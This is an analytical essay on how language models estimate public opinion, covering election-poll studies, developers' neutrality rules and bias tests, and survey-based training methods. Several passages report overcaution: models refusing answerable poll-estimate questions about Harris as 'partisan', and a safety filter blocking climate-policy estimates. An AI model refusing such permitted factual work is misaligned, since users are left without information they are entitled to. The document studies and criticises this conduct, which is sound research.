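The closest evidence comes from Choi and colleagues, who found that models changed their estimates when the prompt contained an argument. But the arguments were about a character's choice in a story, and the experiment didn't vary the user's beliefs or tell the model to be neutral.

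An experiment could test the user's influence with three versions of one conversation. The user says they support the death penalty, says they oppose it, or says nothing about it, and then asks what percentage of US adults supported it in Gallup's latest poll. One more person's opinion adds almost nothing to a poll of 1,200, so a sizeable difference between the model's estimates would be an error.

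The same method works for instructions about the assistant's own stance. Suppose that 70 percent of the public supports a policy, and that a model gives these invented estimates:

| Instruction to the model | Estimated support |
|---|---|
| Argue in favour of the policy | 74% |
| Argue against the policy | 62% |
| Don't take sides | 58% |
| Unrelated instruction of the same length | 68% |

The 12-point gap between the first two rows is the effect of taking a side. The neutrality instruction lowered the estimate by 10 points compared with the unrelated instruction. This drop could reflect either a shift closer to an even split or a lean towards the policy's opponents. Questions on which only a minority is in favour would distinguish these explanations.

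The researcher should ask for the estimate as a fact about a named survey, so that the model doesn't treat the question as part of its role. The researcher should also check, in a separate conversation under the same instruction, that the model's stance changed, because an unchanged estimate means little if the stance didn't change either. Some of the polls should be newer than the model's training data, so that it can't rely on a figure from training.

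The test also needs enough questions to make a finding of no effect informative. If the gap between the "in favour" and "against" estimates varies across questions with a standard deviation of 8 points, 100 questions give a margin of error of about 1.6 points for the average gap. An average gap near zero would then rule out all but a very small effect of these instructions. The test would also need to include the mirrored fine-tuning for open models, because an instruction to argue for a policy may change only what a model writes in that conversation, while a developer's training changes the model itself.

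## What released assistants do with questions about public opinion

Nobody has run most of those experiments, but people already ask released assistants what the public thinks. Outsiders can't use the assistants' replies to isolate the effect of stance, because they don't control how each assistant was trained. The replies do show what users get, which is sometimes a refusal and sometimes a figure the assistant has just looked up.

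### Favourability in the 2024 election

For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen and colleagues gave 12 models a survey of more than 12,000 questions almost every day from July to November 2024. Parikh, Cen and Podimata used part of this data in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (February 2026), which covers nine configurations, including some models both with and without internet access.

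Each model was prompted to predict what percentage of voters would give each possible answer in an exit poll after the election. One question was "Is your opinion of Kamala Harris favorable, or unfavorable?" and another was the same question about Donald Trump. The options were "Favorable", "Unfavorable" and "Omit". The prompts included no persona, so the replies are population estimates.

All nine configurations overestimated Harris's favourability. The median estimate was about 60 percent, roughly 10 to 15 points above the average of five polls. The two least accurate models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, put it well above 80 percent. The two closest to the polls were Gemini 1.0 Pro with internet access and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is older than both GPT-4 models. These estimates are averages over several months, and single replies could be much more accurate. On 23 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated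 42 percent favourable and 51 percent unfavourable, a plausible result for that autumn.

The errors for Trump were smaller, and their direction depended on the poll:

| Poll | Dates in 2024 | People surveyed | Models' estimates of Trump's favourability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | 26–28 July | 1,025 adults | Too high |
| ABC News/Ipsos | 23–27 August | 2,496 adults | Too high, by about 10 to 15 points |
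| Quinnipiac | 23–27 August | 1,611 likely voters | Too low, typically by 5 to 8 points |
| Gallup | 16–28 September | 1,023 adults | Too low, typically by 5 to 8 points |
| CNN | 20–23 October | 1,704 registered voters | Too high |

The ABC News and Quinnipiac polls took place on the same five days. If the models were at least 10 points above one and 5 below the other, the polls were about 15 points apart. Part of that gap may be because one poll surveyed all adults and the other surveyed likely voters. The models' error for Trump is therefore hard to separate from disagreement between the two pollsters.

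The same problem affects the Harris result, but much less. The prompt was about people who would vote in November, while the five polls were of adults or voters weeks or months earlier. That difference could explain a few points, but hardly an estimate above 80 percent when every poll found opinion close to evenly split.

Parikh and colleagues say the pattern resembles a left-leaning error, but they warn against reading it as the models' own preference, since skewed training text could also produce it. Trump had been in the news for a decade, while Harris entered the race only in 2024, so the models had less information about her. That would also explain why the models differed by less than about 10 points on Trump and by far more on Harris. A model whose partisan stance distorted its estimates would probably have underestimated Trump as consistently as it overestimated Harris, and these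 models didn't. But the study didn't measure the models' stances, so it can't rule out that those stances had some influence. Parikh and colleagues also suggest that post-training may have pushed the models towards answers that seemed more socially acceptable.

### Refusals

For Harris, the researchers had to leave out GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro without internet access, because the models declined to answer or gave replies that didn't fit the answer categories. Claude 3 Haiku often replied that it aimed "to avoid making partisan predictions or influencing political outcomes" and advised consulting nonpartisan sources.

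A forecast of what voters will say isn't partisan in itself, since a supporter of either candidate could make it. But a rule against taking sides can block the forecast if a question's subject alone is enough to trigger the rule. A filter that reacts to a candidate's name would block a question about how many people like her as well as one about whether she should win. Similarly, a model trained on examples that pair election questions with polite refusals may learn to refuse questions about elections in general.

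Developers were especially cautious in 2024. ChatGPT referred people who asked where or how to vote to CanIVote.org, a voting-information site (OpenAI, 2024). That works well for questions about polling places, which official sites answer. But no electoral authority publishes what people think of the candidates, so users who ask about that and are referred to a similar site don't get a figure.

Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave no estimates in part of the climate study. This happened when Powdthavee and Geiger turned from people's willingness to pay to 24 questions about how much support Americans think there is for US climate policies such as a carbon tax or the Green New Deal. They attributed it to a safety filter, not a lack of ability. Llama 4 Maverick's average error on the same questions was under 4 points, so they were answerable.

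A model that refuses to estimate public opinion may still have the information to do so. Claude 3 Haiku gave usable percentages for Trump but not for Harris, although the two questions differed only in the name. It may have known less about Harris, but the reason it gave was partisanship rather than a lack of information. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused to rate Harris without internet access but was among the most accurate models with it. That case is less clear, because the search results may have supplied information the model lacked.

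A researcher could test whether a refusing model has the information by rewording the request. The 2024 prompt asked for a prediction about an election that hadn't happened, so some models may have been refusing to forecast. They might have answered a question about a published poll, such as "What did Gallup find in September 2024?"

Refusals also distort a study's results. Suppose six models answer and are off by 20 points on average, while three refuse but would have been off by 5. The study will report an average error of 20 points, although the average for all nine would be 15. Parikh and colleagues suspect a bias in this direction, because the models most likely to give a number may also be the most overconfident. The bias could go the other way if the models that refused would have been the least accurate.

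When a model refuses only some questions, those are likely to be the most heated ones, where a stance-related error would be easiest to find. A low average error on the questions it answers is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on the ones it refuses.

### What the developers' rules say

Both OpenAI and Anthropic now discourage this kind of refusal. According to the section "No topic is off limits" in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, refusing to discuss a polarizing subject is itself a form of agenda, and the assistant should never avoid a topic only because it is sensitive. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), last updated on 20 October, still bases its promise of neutrality on the same part of the Model Spec.

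Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) likewise asks Claude for accuracy on politically sensitive topics and no unsolicited opinions.

Both sets of rules therefore distinguish between reporting opinion and giving one, though neither has a rule specifically about survey questions. OpenAI treats factual and moral questions separately, so its rule against taking a stance covers whether euthanasia should be legal but not how many Americans think it should be, which the model should answer from reliable sources. OpenAI also wants replies to moral questions to include context such as social norms, so a poll result would fit there too.

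Some of the character traits that Anthropic has used in training are harder to apply to questions about public opinion. One is for Claude to provide information on subjects such as abortion without taking sides, which favours reporting poll results. Another is for it to avoid rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". Poll results aren't rhetoric, but a model that learned this trait too broadly might withhold them because they could change someone's mind.

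The rules also make neutrality depend on a fairly accurate estimate of how many people hold each view. OpenAI wants the assistant to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance" and the evidence for it. Anthropic wants several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. If an assistant estimates that 80 percent of voters like a candidate when only half do, and it divides a reply by level of acceptance, it will give her critics a fifth of the space instead of half. The reply will be biased even though the assistant is following its instructions and is not trying to help her.

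### What the neutrality tests score

The companies' published tests don't check for this kind of error. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each topic worded from five political angles. Another model grades the replies on five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
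- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing without a valid reason.

On this scale, where 0 is best and 1 is worst, GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. One of the prompts is "Are young moms happy?", which is partly about what young mothers report in surveys. A reply with a badly wrong percentage could still get a perfect score if it was balanced in tone and coverage.

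Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that approach the same issue from opposite sides. A grading model checks whether the two replies are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refused. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent for even-handedness, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9 percent for Llama 4. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives even-handedness scores of 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

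The grader considers evidence, which Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* lists along with depth of argument and presentation as something that can make two replies unequal. But it compares the replies with each other, not with the facts. Two persuasive essays on the death penalty could be symmetrical even if one stated that 60 percent of Americans are in favour and the other that 60 percent are opposed, in which case at least one of the figures would be false.

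Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' tests for other reasons, including vague definitions, a lack of ratings from people on each side and a focus on the American left and right. They also call the tests proprietary and opaque, which is unfair to Anthropic because it has published its prompts and grading instructions. Their own measure, based on approval from both sides, doesn't score the accuracy of opinion figures either.

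A test from outside the companies deals better with evasive replies because it scores helpfulness separately. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of matching requests about subjects such as socialism and capitalism. They scored whether the tone was consistent across each pair and whether each reply was helpful. A model that hedges on everything scores well for consistency but badly for helpfulness. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0 percent for consistent tone and 76.3 percent for helpfulness, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5 and 72.8 percent. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a blanket attack on Islam, offering a narrower critique instead.

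Researchers could adapt the pairing to population estimates by asking what share of people like each of two rival politicians, or support each of two opposing bills, and comparing the refusal rates and signed errors. This would have shown that Claude 3 Haiku treated Harris and Trump differently, and that the models that answered made larger errors for Harris.

OpenAI says it built its evaluation to train models as well as test them, so what such tests leave out can affect how assistants answer. The White House added outside pressure in July 2025 by requiring "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors. Tuning an assistant on these scores rewards it for sounding balanced but not for getting a poll right. The answer "Americans are divided on this" avoids all five faults that OpenAI's evaluation measures, even when 80 percent of Americans agree.

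### When the assistant looks up a poll

Many assistants can now search the web, so a user who asks about public opinion may get a published poll instead of an estimate from the model's training. In the 2024 data, search didn't reliably help. Versions with internet access changed their answers more often but overestimated Harris just as the others did.

That result may not apply to current products. The researchers had added search to the models with separate software, whereas today's assistants have it built in. The question was also hard to answer by searching, because it was about the result of an exit poll that didn't exist yet. But a careful reader of the polls available at the time would have estimated a figure far below 80 percent.

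Before the 2026 midterm elections, Anthropic tested how often its newer models searched the web. It wrote more than 200 questions on subjects such as candidates, voting procedures and polling, each in three wordings. Claude Opus 4.7 searched for 92 percent of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 95 percent. The test recorded whether the models searched, not whether their answers were right. OpenAI left web search out of its political bias test, saying that it involves separate systems for finding and choosing sources. There still seems to be no published comparison of the newest assistants' public opinion figures with search on and off.

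Such a comparison would measure two different abilities. Without search, the model has to remember a poll or infer the answer from what it has learned. With search, it has to find a suitable poll, notice its date and wording, and copy the right number. A perfect score with search is useful to users, but it is almost no evidence of what the model knows or whether post-training damaged that knowledge.

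An assistant's stance can still influence its answer when it uses search, because it has to choose which poll to cite. In late August 2024, an assistant could have made Trump look about 15 points more or less popular by choosing between Quinnipiac and ABC News, and both figures were genuine. On the death penalty, it could choose between Gallup's plain question and the one that offers life imprisonment as an alternative. A model that tended to pick the poll most favourable to its own side would make a stance-related error even if it quoted every figure correctly.

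A good test would therefore put each question to the assistant in several ways. With search off, the answer would show what the model has learned. With search on, the researcher would record which poll the assistant chose and which others it could have found. With one poll pasted into the prompt, any remaining error would come from misreading or misreporting it. Some questions should come from an unpublished survey, so that search can't find the answers. These would also show whether the assistant says it found no poll or presents a result on a related question as the answer.

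### Whether assistants should give the figures

One reason to give people the figures is that they often misjudge one another's views. Powdthavee and Geiger describe how this holds back action on climate change. People are more willing to contribute when they believe others are contributing, so those who underestimate the support around them do less and say less, which makes the support even harder to see. Correcting the mistake can help break this cycle, though the evidence is mixed, and corrections tend to work best where the misperception is large.

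The benefit depends on the figure the assistant gives. In the climate survey, 69 percent of people were willing, but the perceived share was 43 percent. An estimate of 60 percent would be wrong by 9 points but would still leave the average user much better informed. If the assistant instead reproduced the common belief from its training text and answered 43 percent, it would confirm the mistake, probably with more authority than a neighbour would have.

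The main worry about giving figures is that they may sway people, especially before an election. Stray and colleagues cite several experiments in which conversations with language models changed political attitudes, in one case without anyone intending to persuade. Those experiments don't isolate the effect of a poll result. But if learning that most people would contribute to climate action makes someone more willing to contribute, learning that most people like a candidate might also win that candidate votes.

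Influence of this kind is easier to defend when the figure is accurate and the user can check it. Newspapers print polls throughout a campaign for the same reason. It is much harder to defend when the figure is wrong, and an assistant can repeat the same error to many people. GPT-4o gave the same estimate of Trump's favourability throughout the 2024 study, whatever happened in the campaign. Presenting an old poll as current does similar harm.

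Another danger is that users can mistake majority support for an argument. Majority support doesn't show whether a policy is just, but it will probably sound like a reason if an assistant mentions it when answering that question. OpenAI's rules have the model say that slavery is wrong, without reference to how many people agree. An assistant can reduce the danger by giving polling figures when the user asks for them or when they help describe a dispute, and by keeping them separate from the arguments for each side.

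These are reasons for an assistant to report a figure carefully, but few of them justify withholding it. Giving the pollster, date and question wording solves most of the problems with old polls and lets the user look for a competing one. The case for refusing is strongest when a model that can't search is asked for a forecast close to an election, which is roughly the situation Claude 3 Haiku was in in 2024. The case is weak when the question is about support for a carbon tax, because surveys exist and a refusal leaves the user with whatever they already believed.

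Questions that no pollster has asked are the hardest to answer. The assistant can only infer an answer, and its errors may be large. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should be open about uncertainty, so it could give a rough range, say that it found no survey, and name the closest question that pollsters have asked. A user who reads "perhaps 55 to 75 percent, but this is my guess" gets a rough estimate and is less likely to quote it as a poll result.

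## Training methods meant to make the estimates more accurate

Several teams have trained models on survey results, hoping to get good estimates for questions that no pollster has asked. Their work also helps show how post-training affects a model's knowledge of public opinion. If a little training makes a model's estimates accurate, the model probably had the knowledge already or could easily learn it. If the same training also changes the model's other behaviour, the estimates and that behaviour aren't fully separate.

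### Fine-tuning on survey results

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built a dataset called SubPOP from 3,362 survey questions. They fine-tuned language models on the 3,229 questions from Pew and tested them on the 133 from the General Social Survey (GSS), which a different organisation runs. They also tested the models on about 500 contested Pew questions that weren't in the training set.

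Each training prompt names one of 22 groups, such as people who live in the South, and asks a question. The model assigns a probability to each answer letter, and training reduces the KL divergence between the group's real answers and those probabilities. Training adjusts only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The table shows the Wasserstein distance from the survey results.

| Model | Pew: before | Pew: after | GSS: before | GSS: after |
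|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 0.308 | 0.109 | 0.383 | 0.148 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | – | 0.208 | – |

The chat version of Llama 2 started far behind its base version because it put most of its probability on a single answer letter. After the same training, the two were almost equal on the Pew questions. If post-training had erased what the model had learned in pretraining, the chat version should have stayed well behind. It stayed somewhat behind on the GSS questions, so it may have lost a little of what it had learned, or it may have adapted less well to a different kind of survey.

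Both versions could also have learned the same new facts from the training data. Training on a random quarter of the data produced 72 to 78 percent of the improvement in three models, but that quarter still contained about 800 questions, each with results for 22 groups.

Results for groups outside the training data suggest that the models already had some information about them. SubPOP has no results by age, yet training on it improved Llama 2 7B's estimates for age groups about as much as its other estimates. Some of that improvement could come from better estimates of how Americans in general answer, as with the probes Robbani tested. Suh and colleagues therefore checked whether the estimates depended on the group in the prompt. The trained model's estimate for one level of education matched the answers of people with similar schooling better than those of people with very different schooling,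 although it had trained on only two of the six levels. The model did not show this pattern before training.

Part of the gain comes from spreading the estimates more evenly across the answer options. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained Llama-3.2 1B, a very small assistant, on Pew questions in much the same way. Training lowered the average distance on new questions from 0.22 to 0.13, but just raising the temperature by one fixed amount for all questions lowered it to 0.17.

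### Correcting the shares outside the model

Kambhatla and colleagues corrected the model's output without changing the model. For questions with known survey results, they paired the share the model gave each answer with the real share. They fitted a regression to those pairs, applied it to the model's shares for new questions, and rescaled the results to total 100 percent. Alignment rose by an average of 16.3 points on a 100-point scale, and one to ten known results were sometimes enough.

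The correction can make a model's shares less extreme, but it can't add information about which answers are popular, because the regression receives each share without the answer it belongs to. In an example from the paper, a model asked how much people trust doctors and nurses might estimate that 60 percent would say "a lot", 20 percent "some", 20 percent "not much" and 0 percent "not at all", while the real shares are 25, 50, 10 and 15 percent. The regression must give "some" and "not much" the same corrected share because the model gave both 20 percent, although five times as many people chose "some" as "not much".

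If the model's shares were useless, the best regression would produce the uniform guess every time. This probably explains why nine of the 15 combinations of model and method got the same score of 80.3 on the World Values Survey when the prompts named no group.

The correction helped most where the original answers were worst. With a group named in the prompt, the average score for five models rose from 64.0 to 84.7 when the researchers sampled single answers, but only from 81.1 to 86.2 when the models wrote percentages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for written percentages rose by just two points. Large gains from this method are therefore mostly evidence that sampled answers are too extreme.

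### Learning how answers change between groups

A model trained on survey results should at least be more accurate than the results it trained on. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, point out that earlier studies often left out this comparison. Their method is based on the idea that a model may be unable to estimate accurately how many people like sports cars but may still correctly predict that younger people like them more than middle-aged people do.

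They drew samples of 1,000 to 4,000 respondents from five large surveys and divided them into groups by five or six characteristics, such as age, sex and political leaning. Many of these groups are tiny, so their results are unreliable. Training has two stages:

1. The model learns to match each group's answers in the sample, much as in SubPOP.
2. The researchers take pairs of groups that differ in one characteristic, such as living in a town or in the country. They compare the answers at the same rank in each group (the lowest tenth, the next tenth and so on) and combine the differences across all such pairs to get a typical shift. They apply the shift to one group's estimate and train the other group's estimate towards the result.

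In the second stage, only the smaller group's estimate changes, so the estimate for a group with ten respondents can use information from many others. This assumes that each characteristic has about the same effect whatever the others are. That is often untrue, but the method still worked on real surveys. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the full surveys. These distances use the original answer scales, so they can't be compared with SubPOP's.

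| Source of the estimate | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without training | 0.808 | 0.942 | 0.951 |
| The sample alone, with no model | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Training on answer shares only | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.139 |
| Distribution Shift Alignment | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.113 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained models comes from the survey answers, since the survey sample alone is nearly as accurate. The further gain is still useful to a pollster, because Distribution Shift Alignment reached a given accuracy with 53 to 69 percent less survey data. But statisticians have other ways to use data from similar groups to improve estimates for small ones, and the comparison didn't include a conventional statistical model that does this.

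New questions are a better test of what the model knows, because the training data contains no answers to them. On new World Values Survey questions, Qwen3-32B's distance fell from 0.088 before training to 0.062 after training on answer shares and 0.051 after the second stage. When the countries were also new, the second stage lowered the distance only from 0.073 to 0.069.

Updating only the model's last block and output layer worked about as well as updating the whole model. This is consistent with the finding that retraining only the output step recovers much of a model's hidden accuracy.

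### Training on tasks with many valid answers

After measuring the harm from ordinary post-training, Sorensen and colleagues proposed Spectrum Tuning, a method that covers much more than surveys. Its data comes from more than 40 sources and includes individual people's survey answers, poems in a set form and draws from random processes. Each training text starts with a description of the task, followed by examples in random order. The model learns only from predicting the outputs, such as a person's answers, not the questions.

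When the model predicts the first output, it usually has only the description, so its best strategy is to give each possible output a probability that matches how often it occurs. It can then adjust as it reads more examples from the same person or process. The model goes through the data only once, which makes it less likely to memorize particular answers.

Sorensen and colleagues trained three base models this way and tested them on seven datasets from other sources. In 21 comparisons with the base models, the trained models' answer probabilities were closer to the target in 10, about as close in 10 and further away in one. The trained models also assigned more than 90 percent of their probability to valid answers, compared with about half for the base models.

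A further experiment applied Spectrum Tuning to finished assistants. On the same tests, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.228 for ordinary assistants and 0.083 for base models. After Spectrum Tuning it was 0.069, whether the method was applied to base models or assistants. So on average, post-training had done no lasting damage to the abilities these tasks require. But the average covers film reviews and coloured balls drawn from an urn as well as opinions, so there could still be lasting damage on politically sensitive questions.

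### A separate reward for each sample

Jang and colleagues found that models can describe proportions but often fail to match them in their answers. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, September 2026) reports an extreme case, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave heads a probability of 67.8 percent when the prompt stated that the coin lands heads 0.5 percent of the time. The paper's method uses reinforcement learning to correct this mismatch.

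They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. For each prompt, the model writes a group of replies, and each reply gets a reward. Training then makes replies with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

This causes a problem when the goal is a distribution. A single "yes" is neither right nor wrong if the target is 60 percent yes and 40 percent no. Scoring the whole group instead gives every reply the same reward, so the model learns nothing, however far off the group is. For example, if the model gives nine yeses and one no, the group's total variation distance from the target is 0.30, and every reply gets a reward of −0.30. The average is also −0.30, so subtracting it leaves zero for every reply.

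Arabi and colleagues instead give reply $i$, whose answer is $x_i$, the reward

$$A_i = 2\left(q(x_i)-\hat p_{-i}(x_i)\right)$$

where $q(x_i)$ is the target share for that answer and $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is the share of the other replies that gave it. Here are the rewards for the same ten replies:

| | Each "yes" | The one "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Group reward | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Group reward minus the average | 0 | 0 |
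| Separate reward | −0.58 | 0.80 |
| Separate reward minus the average | −0.14 | 1.24 |

Training now makes "no" more likely and "yes" less likely. The formula leaves out the reply's own answer because counting it would push the model towards repeating itself. Subtracting the average brings back a little of that push, but with 64 replies per group the effect moves the ideal result by at most 0.016 in total variation distance.

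The size of the reward matters as well as its direction. When the researchers based the reward only on whether an answer was too rare or too common, training worked for most distributions but failed on those with many rare answers. An answer with a target of 0.1 percent would have kept becoming more common until it reached about 1 percent. Splitting the replies into four subgroups and giving each subgroup one score did not lower the typical error.

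The team then trained the model on draws from urns and on opinion questions, with the correct shares stated in the prompt. On new prompts of both kinds, training removed 80 to 92 percent of the error beyond what a perfect random sampler would have had. When the prompts left out the shares and gave only the context, such as the respondent's country, training still removed 56 to 69 percent. The model may have started using what it knew about those countries, but simply giving more varied answers would also have reduced the error.

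### Costs and side effects

Accuracy on surveys doesn't always carry over to other settings. For *MindVote*, Mao, Tao and Wang (2025) collected 1,959 polls from Reddit and the Chinese social network Weibo and added a machine translation of each. They asked 15 models to write the percentage of votes for each option. The table compares three models trained on SubPOP with general-purpose versions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing equal shares for every option scores 0.701.

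| Model | General-purpose version | SubPOP version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.844 | 0.805 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.807 | 0.774 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.808 | 0.782 |

Mao and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that training on surveys makes models worse at predicting opinion in more natural settings. The survey-trained SubPOP versions are base models with an adapter, trained to put probabilities on answer letters, while the general-purpose versions were instruction-tuned. In the test, both had to reason step by step and write percentages in a fixed format, which the SubPOP versions had never learned to do. The two smaller SubPOP models still picked the most popular option slightly more often than their general-purpose counterparts. A fairer test would compare the answer-letter probabilities of the base models with and without the adapter.

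Jo looked for side effects more directly and found that they depended on the training data. After training on Pew questions, the small Llama model got worse at MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in almost all 15 subjects shown. Both tasks use answer letters, so learning to spread probability over the letters may have made the model less likely to strongly favor one letter on questions with one right answer.

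Jo separately trained the same model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, where contestants guess the most common replies to prompts such as "name something people read". Its MMLU results improved, but it lost much of its creative ability. It cut off about one story in three and often left out the punchline of a joke, probably because training on short answers had taught it to stop after a few words. The opinion training had no such effect.

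The training method also affects how well a model keeps its other abilities. Arabi and colleagues compared their reward-based method with ordinary supervised training on the same artificial distributions. Supervised training lowered MMLU scores by 10 percentage points and scores on an instruction-following test by 23, while the reward-based method left both almost unchanged. The version of their method that included opinion questions lowered MMLU scores by 2.1 points.

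These checks leave out most of what a developer would need to know before using such training on a public assistant:

| Method | Output it changes | Other behaviour the researchers report testing |
|---|---|---|
| SubPOP | Answer-letter probabilities, and so sampled answers | None |
| Correction by regression | Written percentages or pooled answers, after the model has replied | None, but the model itself is unchanged |
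| Distribution Shift Alignment | Answer-letter probabilities, and so sampled answers | None |
| Spectrum Tuning | Sampled answers, including free text | General abilities, and the variety and validity of replies |
| Separate rewards | Sampled answers | General knowledge and instruction-following |
| Jo's training | Sampled answers | General knowledge and replies to eight open questions |

Only Jo's test included questions about the model's own stance. Its eight questions included "What are your thoughts on the death penalty?" and one about universal healthcare. Jo generated 100 replies to each and saw no discernible difference after the opinion training. This result is encouraging, but it comes from an informal reading of replies from a one-billion-parameter model. None of the teams reports testing whether its models still refused harmful requests. For SubPOP and the main version of Spectrum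 Tuning there was little to test, because both started from base models that had never learned to refuse. Sorensen and colleagues leave open in a footnote whether companies can offer models that match human distributions "while maintaining safety constraints".

### Sampling opinions and reporting them

All the methods that change a model's weights mainly train its sampled answers, which is the riskier choice for a public assistant. If a developer used the separate rewards to make an assistant's own answers to Gallup's death penalty question match the public's, the assistant would be distributionally pluralistic, but about 94% of its replies would take a side.

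The training would also work against neutrality directly. No survey offers "I'm an assistant and don't take sides" as an answer, so the target share for that reply is zero. Under the formula above, such a reply never gets a positive reward, and it gets a negative one whenever another reply in the group also declines. An assistant that at first declined every time would learn to take sides as soon as it produced a few partisan answers.

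The actual experiments are milder than this, because their prompts ask the model to draw from a stated distribution or to answer as a member of a group. A model could learn to do that on request and still stay neutral when a user asks for its own view. But the training might also change how it answers such questions, which is why the missing checks on stance matter.

Training a model to report opinion avoids the conflict, because the right answer is the same in every conversation. Each written estimate can also get its own reward, so GRPO needs no special formula. If 60 percent of people support a policy and four replies estimate 50, 60, 70 and 90 percent, their errors are 10, 0, 10 and 30 points, with an average of 12.5. Training would strongly favour the estimate of 60 percent, slightly favour those of 50 and 70, and discourage the one of 90.

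A developer could reward accurate estimates in this way and, in the same round of training, reward neutral replies when users ask for the model's opinion. Training for one goal could still affect the other because both would change the same weights, but no reply would have to fail one goal to meet the other. Researchers who need simulated respondents could keep the sampling behaviour in a separate adapter like SubPOP's and load it only for survey work.
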